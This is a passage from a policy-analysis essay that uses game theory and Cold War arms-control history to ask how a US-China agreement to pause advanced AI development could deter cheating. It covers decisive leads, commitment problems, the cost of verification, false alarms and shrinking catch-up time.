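All this assumes that the cheat eventually falls back to R. Fearon notes that conditional retaliation can fail when a move changes the parties' future power. In his example, a civil war ends in an agreement to share power. If the faction that gains control of the state uses it to destroy its opponents, they cannot retaliate.

An AI breakout could work in the same way. Let π be the probability that k periods of unanswered cheating produce a permanent lead, so that the cheat keeps receiving T instead of falling back to R. The condition for compliance becomes

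(1 − π)δᵏ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With the original payoffs and a year of unanswered cheating, cheating becomes the better choice once π passes about 51%. More patience raises this limit, but only to 68% even when δ is almost 1, because a patient government gives more weight to a permanent lead as well as to future punishment. With δ still almost 1, the limit drops to 30% if T is 6 and to 5% if T is 30.

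Even in a laboratory game, a large final prize can outweigh the smaller rewards along the way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has two players choose in each round between a safe move, which advances them one step at a cost of 1, and an unsafe move, which advances them one and a half. The prize is 4 in each round and 100 for the whole race. The game lasts nine rounds on average, so the final prize is nearly three times the round prizes combined. Falling behind led players to take more risks. People playing for points are a poor stand-in for governments, but the result suggests that a player who is losing may give up on caution before the race is over.

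### The case for a decisive lead

A lead is decisive if the side behind can no longer undo its effects. The usual argument that AI could provide such a lead starts with using AI to do AI research, which could turn a short lead in time into a large gap in capability. In Gan's model, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Two identical programmes three months apart would therefore look close for most of that time, but when the first finished, the other would be only halfway there.

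The leader would then have to turn this capability into power. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that no missile could get through. Either would remove the rival's nuclear deterrent. A state that no longer feared retaliation could stop others from catching up by sabotaging their data centres or threatening to bomb them, so they could no longer credibly threaten to resume racing.

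Each step is open to doubt. Fearon disputes the military step in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming first strike would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because nobody can rehearse it against the real target. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon concludes that even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Sceptics also point out, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, that even brilliant designs have to be procured and produced, so a country can't deploy a missile shield as fast as it can copy a model.

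### How far behind the followers are

Followers can also copy. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, through channels such as published methods and departing employees. Evidence from late 2026 is consistent with short leads. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took to match earlier scores of the best proprietary ones. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a similar estimate from Mozilla.

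Others expect the gap to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Gul (2026), however, in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, so a setback at one Chinese company would not take China out of the race.

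These lags are weaker evidence against a permanent lead than they seem. They are measured between models that companies have released, and a government breaking a treaty would release nothing. Its rival could not question the secret model or train on its answers, so copying would slow down when it mattered most. A three-month lag is also small only while progress is steady, and in Gan's scenario the entire second half of the progress takes three months.

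Copying helps a follower catch up, but not pull ahead. Gan considers a 36-month pause in which the follower cheats from the first day and the leader never responds. The follower overtakes the paused leader, but then has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. So in this scenario, a breakout by the follower is decisive only if a temporary lead can do lasting damage. A leader that cheats starts ahead and doesn't have this problem, so Beijing has more reason to worry about a permanent American lead than Washington has to worry about a permanent Chinese one.

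Governments will act on what they believe AI can do. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' volume that fear of an AI that could disarm a rival could provoke a preventive attack, even if no such AI is possible. The same fear raises a government's estimate of T, and so its temptation to cheat.

### Why hidden warheads mattered less

In nuclear arms control, a small violation seldom risked giving the cheater a permanent victory. If two states have 1,000 warheads each and one hides another 20, the other can still destroy the cheater. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes this as a case of decreasing returns, because a state that can already devastate its enemy after suffering an attack gains little from being able to do it twice. The payoff from cheating (T) is therefore barely above the payoff from mutual compliance (C), and inspectors can miss a few warheads without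 undermining the treaty.

The contrast depends on the size of the arsenals. If two states had given up all their warheads, one that secretly kept 20 would have a monopoly. The race to build the first bomb differed from both cases because an unfinished bomb was worth very little compared with a finished one. Stafford and Trager think advanced AI is closer to that race, although AI also yields benefits before the race ends. Unlike a hidden warhead, a hidden model can also help build its successor.

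Defensive technology was the other exception. A working missile shield could have made a rival's thousand warheads useless, which is one reason for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If Fearon is right that AI can't provide such a shield, nuclear weapons limit what an AI lead can achieve, and the old contrast is smaller than it seems. The leader might still gain much wealth and influence, but the follower would still be able to retaliate.

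### Promises that a stronger state can break

Even a temporary lead can wreck an agreement. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can do so even when neither side has secrets, because the state about to become stronger can't bind itself to be generous later.

Suppose two patient states share benefits worth 1 a year, and a war would destroy 20% of them and give the rest to the winner. The rising state would win with a probability of 40% today and 70% next year. If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year. If it waits, its rival can demand 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, leaving it 0.44. So it fights, although both states would do better with an equal split. The rising state would gladly promise that split today. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the offer fails because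 both states know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

If the probability had risen only to 60%, the declining state could have kept up to 0.52 and would have had no reason to fight. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in a single period exceeds the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. For patient states in this example, the critical shift is 25 percentage points. Speed matters because the rising state can compensate its rival only out of what they share each year, and a sudden rise leaves little time to do so.

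Powell also considers concessions that themselves change the balance of power, such as giving up territory. Small concessions that bring small changes in power need not lead to war. Conceding a mountain pass is more dangerous, because whoever holds it may suddenly become much stronger. Reaching the point at which AI can carry out its own research might bring a similar jump in power.

The model is about war, and a nuclear war would destroy so much that no shift in power could make it worthwhile. In Powell's formula, this is true once fighting destroys half of the benefits. Sabotage and racing cause much smaller losses, so the argument applies better to them. Stafford and Trager find a peaceful version of the same problem. A leader might offer to pay a laggard to stay out of the race, but once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses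 the deal.

Verification can't solve this problem by itself, because inspectors can establish what a rival has today but not how it will behave when it is stronger. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight in the 1930s as it learned more about Hitler's aims. An agreement is more likely to succeed if it prevents sudden shifts in power, for example by controlling how fast each side may restart after a pause. Gan adds that power can shift during a pause even when the visible gap stays the same, because both sides keep adding chips.

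### A long future makes for hard bargaining

A long shadow of the future can help a treaty, but Fearon's main point is that it also makes the treaty harder to negotiate. Governments have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and they have more reason to bargain hard over terms that will last for decades.

In Fearon's model of the negotiation, each side holds out for its preferred deal until one gives in. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, measured against having no agreement. If both governments discount the future by 10% a year, the average delay in the slowest equilibrium is one year. The average rises to two years at 5% and five years at 2%, because more patient governments lose less by waiting and gain more from getting their preferred deal.

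He also expects parties to bargain seriously mainly when they think they could enforce the result. American and Soviet negotiators spent six years on a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. In 1963 they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which needed no inspections. Satellites later made it possible to monitor missile limits, and in the talks that produced the 1972 agreements, the two sides argued hardest over which missiles to count and how many each could have.

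Some governments delay an agreement because they expect to win. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and that America should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. An American official who expects chip restrictions to leave China nine months behind could reason the same way today, while a Chinese official looking at a lag of 93 days could decide that waiting favours Beijing. As long as each can find figures to support that view, both have a reason to put off an agreement.

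Fearon cautions that discount rates are hard to measure, his cases are few, and the result may not hold if negotiators can split the difference freely. The model also implies that governments settle faster when the gains from cooperation will soon disappear. Officials who believe that AI will become uncontrollable within two or three years therefore have a strong reason not to haggle. But if they also believe that whoever is ahead at that point will stay ahead, they have little reason to trust any agreement they sign.

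## How much detection is needed to deter cheating

A government that doesn't trust its rival can still sign an agreement if it expects to discover cheating in time to respond. In *The Faces of Verification*, Perry (1977) wrote that states can do without verification if they trust each other, or if any violation would be obvious or unimportant. An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI meets neither condition, because a state might well hide a training run and gain a great deal from it. Such an agreement therefore needs some verification, but detection can be far from certain. In Gan's model of a pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. That figure rests on several assumptions, and the two most doubtful are that the victim would respond and that every finding of cheating is correct.

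### Three tasks

In 1989 a US government group assessed how to verify START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. According to Gan's summary, the group distinguished three tasks: collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures in time.

Suppose satellites show that a Chinese or American data centre is giving off more heat than its declared work would explain. Analysts then have to judge whether the extra computation could produce a model far beyond the agreed limit or only a slightly better version of a permitted one. If the first is likely, the other government has to restart its own programme before it falls too far behind. Even excellent satellites are of little use if that government did not keep its chips running and its researchers employed during the pause.

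Countermeasures can also fail for political reasons. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for RAND, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh what it gains. The title of his article in *Foreign Affairs* the next year, *After Detection – What?* (1961), put the problem as a question. The memorandum discusses four kinds of consequence:

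- the reaction of world opinion;
- the political reaction of the injured country;
- military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement;
- military and political measures that go further than that.

Restoration reduces the violator's payoff from T to R, and harsher measures, such as sanctions, reduce it below R. Bad publicity alone leaves the payoff at T, minus any harm from the embarrassment. Gan's model includes only restoration, so it omits penalties that could make deterrence easier, as well as the possibility that a government protests and then does nothing.

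### Effective verification and the demand for certainty

American officials argued for years about how good verification had to be. In June 1989, shortly before the START talks resumed, Scowcroft (1989), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft) to President Bush*, warned that US policy leaned heavily towards a standard that allowed no undetected cheating. According to a staff paper attached to the memorandum, meeting that standard would strain the intelligence services, require expensive new equipment and open American facilities to Soviet inspectors, who might learn more than the treaty required. The paper added that the United States could not verify some of its own proposals with high confidence, however much it spent.

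The strict standard also affected what the treaty could contain. Missiles that move by road or rail are hard to count, a major reason the United States had proposed banning them. But they are also hard to destroy in a surprise attack, and President Bush had just decided to fund two American types. Earlier, the first US-Soviet limits on strategic missiles had also applied to launchers rather than to missiles or warheads partly because of what each side could monitor (Congressional Research Service 1982).

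The alternative was "effective" verification. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes the definition that the negotiator Paul Nitze gave the Senate during hearings on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Under this definition, if the other side exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect it early enough to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Nitze's standard covers all three tasks and allows some undetected cheating, as long as it wouldn't change the military balance.

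The paper attached to Scowcroft's memorandum illustrated this with a state that gains 500 weapons by cheating. The extra weapons probably wouldn't matter if each side was allowed 10,000, but they might if each was allowed 1,000. START left both sides with many thousands, so the Arms Control Association's *Verifying START* concluded that only large-scale cheating would be militarily significant and that such cheating would be easy to detect. The association campaigns for arms control, but here its reasoning matches the White House staff's.

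An AI agreement has no obvious equivalent of the 500 weapons. The White House paper called the judgement of military significance the most difficult part of the standard, even though the people making it could count warheads and calculate what they would destroy. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, note that nuclear inspectors can decide how often to visit an enrichment plant by calculating how long the state would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Nobody can reliably do the same for AI, because the relationship between training computation and capability is poorly understood. A secret training run of a given size might achieve very little one year and a great deal the next, after a better algorithm has appeared.

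There was also a reasonable case for a strict standard. The White House paper warned that a looser one might lead Moscow or Congress to think the administration was willing to condone some cheating. When Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition in 1992, he added that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. With AI, such a pattern could itself be the violation if a developer split a forbidden training run into smaller ones.

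The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* (1987) argued that Moscow could follow American compliance through the press, public debate and congressional hearings, while Washington had no comparable view of the Soviet Union. The United States probably has a similar disadvantage with China today, though a smaller one, because American AI companies keep their most valuable research private. An inspection system that treats both countries identically might therefore leave Beijing better informed than Washington.

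### The monitoring that deters

Nitze's definition doesn't specify how likely detection has to be. In *Getting Out of the Starting Block*, Graybeal (1989) proposed that effective verification should deter militarily significant violations. That makes the problem easier to calculate, because a risk of detection well short of certainty can deter a government. Gan uses a model to calculate how large that risk must be.

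Monitoring intensity, written m, is the rate at which monitoring would produce a true finding of an ongoing violation, per month. Gan assumes that a finding is equally likely at every moment while the violation lasts. The chance that monitors find nothing in w months is then

e^(−mw),

where e is about 2.718. At an intensity of 0.05, for example, a violation has a 95% chance of surviving one month without a finding and a 55% chance of surviving a year.

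The response window, w, is the time within which a violation must be detected for a response to still work. Gan's example starts with a window of 12 months, which is how long the follower needs to catch up with a leader that has halted. The window gets shorter as the pause goes on. The example also assumes that the leader can restart at once. The calculation has three steps.

First, work out what cheating is worth when the rival complies. With probability e^(−mw) no finding comes in time, and the cheat gets T. Otherwise the rival restarts and both race, so the cheat gets R. The expected payoff is

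e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Second, require that complying be worth at least as much. Compliance pays C, and subtracting R from both sides gives

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R.

Third, take logarithms and solve for the intensity:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

With C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0, the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. Dividing by 12 months gives an intensity of 0.0319 findings a month, or a 32% chance of a finding within the 12-month window. A cheater then has a 68% chance of getting 3.2 and a 32% chance of getting 1.0, for an average of 2.5, the same as it would get by complying.

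The required chance of detection can also be written as (T − C) / (T − R), the same fraction that determined how long a violation could go unanswered in the repeated game. Detection doesn't have to be likely here because getting caught lowers a cheat's payoff by 2.2, more than three times the 0.7 it could gain by cheating.

Halving the window doubles the required intensity, so a six-month window would need 0.0638 findings a month. The required intensity also depends on how well the government believes it could control a dangerous system. A government that put the risk of catastrophe from a lone breakout at 12%, instead of Gan's 20%, would value an unanswered breakout at 3.6, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 32% to 42%. Inspectors can't observe that belief, so a treaty designed around the baseline might fail to deter an overconfident government.

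### The monitoring both sides would pay for

More monitoring deters better, but somebody has to pay for it. Gan assumes that each country pays η for every unit of intensity, in the same units as the payoffs, and pays before it knows whether the other will comply. If both then comply, each is left with C − ηm. Without an agreement each gets R. Neither will sign unless

C − ηm ≥ R, which means m ≤ (C − R) / η.

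In the example, η is 27, so the most either side will accept is 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. This is well above the 0.0319 needed to deter cheating, so an agreement is possible. Both governments prefer the lowest intensity that works. At 0.0319, monitoring takes away 0.86 of the 1.5 that each gains from cooperation, leaving a payoff of 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

The formula lets us calculate what a demand for certainty would entail. The table keeps the 12-month window and Gan's other numbers and varies only the chance of catching a breakout in time.

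| Chance of a timely finding | Findings per month | Cost to each side | Payoff from complying, after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 49% | 0.0556 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.1155 | 3.12 | −0.62 |
| 90% | 0.1919 | 5.18 | −2.68 |
| 99% | 0.3838 | 10.36 | −7.86 |

Each halving of the chance of missing a breakout adds 1.56 to the cost of verification, slightly more than the whole gain from cooperation. A 90% chance of detection would cost more than three times that gain. Two governments that insisted on it would end up racing, although both would have done better under a treaty with much weaker inspections. Scowcroft's staff had the same objection to near-perfect verification.

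Gan chose the figure of 27, and it is not an estimate of what inspections would cost. The assumption that every unit costs the same is also doubtful. Extra pictures from an existing satellite cost almost nothing, while a permanent team of inspectors in every large data centre would be expensive. If the first units are cheap and later ones are expensive, a modest treaty is easier to reach than the example suggests, and near-certainty is even harder. Gan also counts only money and effort, leaving out the secrets that a state reveals to inspectors, which may matter more to some governments.

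A bigger prize for cheating can also push the detection rate needed for deterrence above what governments will pay for. If T rises from 3.2 to 4 while C and R stay the same, deterrence requires 0.0578 findings a month, just over the 0.0556 limit, so no agreement is possible at that monitoring cost. If monitoring cost twice as much, the limit would fall to 0.0278, which is too low to deter cheating even when T is 3.2.

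### What a 32% chance leaves open

At Gan's threshold, an attempted breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. Detection takes about 31 months on average, more than twice as long as the window. The threshold works through a government's incentives, so it protects the other side only if that government weighs the odds roughly as the model assumes. A leader who is desperate, badly informed or drawn to risk may attempt a breakout anyway.

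Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse consider this unacceptable for AI. They argue that a catastrophe could make any later penalty pointless, so an agreement has to prevent violations, not just deter them. Their proposal relies on chips that would block forbidden computations. Their standard would be hard to meet with inspections alone. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10% in the example, inspections would have to produce the 0.1919 findings a month in the table, and governments would pay for that only if the unit cost fell from 27 to below 8.

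A 68% chance that an attempted breakout succeeds matters less if governments are unlikely to attempt one. If deterrence reduced the chance of an attempt to 5%, the overall chance of a successful breakout would be 3.4%. Two governments that would otherwise face a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race might well accept that risk. They would have less reason to accept it if they thought a successful breakout would leave one of them permanently at the other's mercy.

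Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, because a government that expects its rival to race cannot do better by pausing. Monitoring reduces the loss to a government that complies while its rival cheats. At the threshold, that government has a 32% chance of detecting the cheating and getting 1.0, and a 68% chance of getting 0.6, for an average of 0.73. But it would have got 1.0 by racing from the start. If both governments sign a treaty, pay for monitoring and then cheat, they do worse than with no treaty, since each gets 1.0 minus the 0.86 it spent on monitoring.

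The minimum intensity deters only a government that is certain its rival will comply. At that intensity, 0.0319, complying and cheating are worth the same against a rival that complies, so any doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. With more monitoring, a government can have some doubt and still do better by complying. The stag hunt formula, applied to Gan's numbers, implies that a government should comply at an intensity of 0.045 if it is at least 52% sure that its rival will. At 0.0556, the highest intensity that either government would pay for, it needs to be only 36% sure. Negotiators therefore have a good reason to buy more monitoring than the minimum, even though Gan's two governments prefer the cheapest version.

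### Whether the victim would respond

These calculations assume that a government restarts its programme once it catches the other cheating. It will do so only if restarting is better than continuing to wait, that is, if R is greater than S. By the time a finding arrives, the money spent on monitoring has gone and no longer affects the choice. Using the payoffs from Gan's model, with χ for a country's share of control in a race and Z for the value of control, restarting pays when

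(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the strategic control that the victim recovers by racing, discounted for the chance that a mutual race ends in catastrophe. In the example it is 0.6 × ½ × 4 = 1.2. The right side is what the victim loses by racing. Developing AI costs 0.6 more than pausing, and a second country in the race raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, which lowers expected survival by another 0.2. The total loss of 0.8 is less than 1.2, so the threat to restart is credible.

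The margin is fairly small. The threat failed in the game of chicken because a mutual race was too dangerous to start, and it can also fail if the victim cares more about survival. If Y, the value of surviving, were 4 instead of 1, the right side would rise to 1.4, so the victim would prefer to wait and no amount of monitoring would deter its rival.

A side may cheat even if it thinks its victim might respond to a timely finding by restarting. If it puts the probability of that response at r, it is deterred only if r times the chance of a timely finding is at least 32%, so when r is below 32%, even perfect detection isn't enough. If r is one half, the chance of a finding has to be 64%, which requires 0.084 findings a month, well above what either side would accept. With the most monitoring they would accept, r must be at least 65%.

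This calculation puts a number on Iklé's question about what happens after detection. Keeping a restart plan ready and giving officials the authority to use it would make a government's response more believable, which could do more to deter cheating than buying better satellites. A penalty beyond restoration would also help. If sanctions reduce a detected cheat's payoff by a further 1.0, the required chance of a timely finding drops from 32% to 22%. But the penalty also has to be credible. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) notes that the usual punishment for a violation is to withdraw or to violate the agreement in return, which ends the agreement for both sides. Governments are reluctant to do that over a minor violation.

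### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding by the monitors is true and that both governments know this. In practice, evidence about AI will often be ambiguous. A data centre may use more power because it is training a forbidden model or because its customers are using it more than usual. An inspector who reacts to every such sign will accuse states that have complied.

Suppose 5% of states under an agreement cheat, and monitors flag 90% of the cheaters and 10% of the innocent states. Out of 1,000 states, 50 cheat and monitors flag 45 of them. They also flag 95 of the 950 innocent states. Only 45 of the 140 flagged states, or about 32%, cheated. (The match with the chance of detection in Gan's example is a coincidence.) The monitors are fairly accurate, but most of the states they flag are innocent because most states comply.

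A government that received such an alarm would usually do better to wait. With Gan's payoffs, restarting leads to a race and is worth 1.0 whether or not the rival was guilty, assuming that an innocent rival restarts in reply. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the rival is cheating and 2.5 if it isn't. Restarting is the better choice only when the probability of guilt exceeds

(C − R) / (C − S) = 1.5 / 1.9,

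which is about 79%. One alarm falls far short. If a second and independent check has the same error rates, it confirms about 40 of the 45 true alarms and fewer than 10 of the 95 false ones. The accusation is then right 81% of the time, barely enough to justify a restart.

The second check reduces the share of cheats that monitors catch from 90% to 81%, and it uses up part of the response window. If it takes three of the twelve months, the first finding has to arrive within nine months. The intensity needed for deterrence then rises by a third, from 0.0319 to 0.0426 findings a month, even if the check never clears a guilty state.

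The check must also be independent, as a false accusation from the Cold War shows. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, correcting for the different geology of the Soviet and American test sites. According to Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, the correction was much too small, so the Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. Government agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, and President Reagan broke the tie by charging it with a "likely" violation. More seismic readings with the same correction would have repeated the error. In 1988 American scientists took measurements at the Soviet site by another method, and in 1990 President Bush withdrew the charge.

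Hafemeister blames politics as well as geology. He thinks the administration wanted to relieve the pressure to join Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. He isn't a neutral witness, because his department lost the argument, but later measurements supported its position. An American or Chinese government tired of a pause could use an ambiguous reading of an AI data centre in the same way.

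Game theorists study such problems as inspection games. Gan points to Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty's book *Compliance Quantified* (1996) and to a survey by Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir (2002). These games start from an ordinary statistical test, in which an inspector decides how much evidence to require before raising an alarm. Requiring less evidence catches more violations but also accuses more innocent states. The test becomes a game because the inspected state can choose its behaviour, and even manipulate the data, with the inspector's rule in mind.

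False alarms weaken deterrence because they reduce the reward for good behaviour. Let f be the chance that a false alarm ends an agreement that both sides are keeping. Compliance is then worth (1 − f)C + fR, and the condition for deterrence becomes

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / ((1 − f)(C − R))] / w.

The highest detection rate that either side will pay for falls to (1 − f)(C − R) / η, where f is the chance that inspections wreck an honest agreement. In Gan's example, an f of 10% raises the rate needed for deterrence from 0.0319 to 0.0407 findings a month and lowers the highest rate governments will pay for from 0.0556 to 0.0500. The two rates are equal when f is about 16%. Above that, deterrence needs more detection than governments will pay for, so an inspection system would be useless at the assumed cost, however well it caught cheats.

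Alarms become less reliable when deterrence works. If only 1% of states cheat, a single alarm from the test above is right about 8% of the time, and two independent alarms are right 45% of the time. A government that waited until it was 79% sure would not respond even to two alarms, and cheating would become attractive again to a rival that understood this. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir analyse a remedy in which the inspector announces its strategy in advance and commits to it. Two governments could do something similar by agreeing beforehand that a defined finding entitles the other side to inspect a site within a fixed number of days, and to resume development if its inspectors are turned away. An innocent state could then clear itself by admitting the inspectors, while a guilty one would have to choose between being exposed and letting its rival resume development.

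## Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

In the calculations so far, a government had 12 months to discover a breakout and respond. Gan's main result is that this window shrinks as a pause goes on, even if both sides comply perfectly and neither gains on the other. A ban on training better models doesn't stop anyone from installing more chips, and the more chips a cheater has, the less time it needs to train a better model. Nuclear negotiators have dealt with a similar problem when working on breakout time.

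### Breakout time in nuclear agreements

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear bomb. Estimates usually assume 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Analysts calculate breakout time from the number and type of centrifuges a state has for enriching uranium, and from the size and enrichment level of its stockpile. Before the first limits in 2013, Iran needed two to three months. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years and to a small stockpile of low-enriched uranium for fifteen. These limits raised its breakout time to about a year.

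The one-year breakout time was meant to leave time for a response, but it was temporary. Under the deal, breakout time would have stayed at a year or more for at least ten years and then begun to fall as limits expired from January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). President Obama acknowledged the problem in 2015, describing a fear that by years 13 to 15 advanced centrifuges would have cut breakout times "almost down to zero", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015). The State Department then said he had meant a future without a deal, as reported in The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment* (2015). That is hard to reconcile with the transcript, where he goes on to say how much more the United States would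 know about Iran's programme by then.

The deal collapsed before its limits expired. The United States left in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by May 2025 US intelligence estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week. American officials thought that even a return to the limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran had since learned to run better centrifuges.

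Breakout time is also a narrow measure. The one-year estimate covered only declared facilities, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. It left out the time needed to turn uranium into a weapon. And it measured what Iran could do, not what it intended to do. The Arms Control Association noted in 2020 that the breakout time had fallen a long way in a year, with no sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

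### How long a follower needs to catch up

The equivalent in Gan's model is catch-up time, the number of months a follower needs to match the capability of a leader that has halted. AI has no counterpart to the 25 kilograms, so Gan has to derive catch-up time from assumptions about how a follower progresses.

A follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a certain amount of capability each month, written a. Diffusion, meaning ideas that reach it from the leader, closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is a + δG. Once the leader halts, diffusion gets weaker as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy, and the last stretch depends mostly on the follower's own research. If a stays constant, the catch-up time from an initial gap G₀ is

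T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The ratio u compares the two sources of progress at the moment of the halt.

For example, suppose the initial gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts out gaining 16.7 points a month. If it was keeping pace with the leader before the pause, it is six months behind. During the pause, the follower slows down because diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks. The gap falls to 59 points after three months, 31 after six, and about 12 after nine. The follower catches up after 12 months, twice as long as the original lead.

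However, Gan assumes the catch-up time of 12 months, along with a lead of six months, and works backwards to the amount of diffusion that would make the two consistent. Both figures are judgements taken from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. This fitting produces the estimate that 81% of the follower's early progress comes from the leader. Nobody has measured that share, and it is sensitive to the inputs. With a catch-up time of 12 months, the simple formula gives a share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

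### The agreement clock

During a pause the two countries stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes that their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, because data centres also serve customers. He also assumes diminishing returns, so doing research twice as fast takes four times the compute. The follower's potential research speed therefore doubles with every year of the pause, though it doesn't use that speed while it complies.

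Suppose the follower in the example starts to cheat after one year. The gap is still 100 points and diffusion works as before, but the follower's own research now adds 6.8 points a month, so the formula gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months. If the follower starts after two years instead, its research adds 13.5 points a month and the catch-up time is 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which the follower's research also speeds up while it is catching up, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

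The required monitoring rises as the window shrinks. Deterring a breakout takes 0.383 findings divided by the window in months, by the formula derived earlier. With Gan's baseline payoffs and costs, the pause develops as follows:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, months | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
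| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Neither government will pay for more than 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The catch-up time falls below it at month 18.9. A higher rate of findings could still deter a breakout after that, but both governments would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for the inspections.

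The time to respond can shrink without anyone cheating. The gap between the best American and Chinese models would be the same at month 24 as on the first day, but either side could advance faster if it chose to, much as a state can add centrifuges, and so be able to enrich uranium faster, without enriching any.

### What moves the date

Month 18.9 depends on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. He varies them one at a time:

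| Change to the example | Last review date at which both sides would continue |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
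| Full-speed development would take 36 months instead of 18 | Month 19.1 |

The cost of monitoring has the largest effect. If it were halved, the time to respond would not run out during the 36-month pause that Gan considers. After month 31.8, the remaining pause is shorter than the catch-up time, so a breakout started then would not overtake the leader before its scheduled restart. The restart delay matters almost as much, since each month the leader spends getting its researchers and chips back to work makes the time to respond run out about four months earlier.

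Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable. In the baseline, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the treaty requires the follower to match the leader and inspectors verify that it does, the simulated risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause falls by 32%. Gan applies that reduction to the 10% risk in the payoffs, which raises the value of mutual compliance from 2.5 to 2.6. Each side then has less incentive to cheat, both will pay more for monitoring, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

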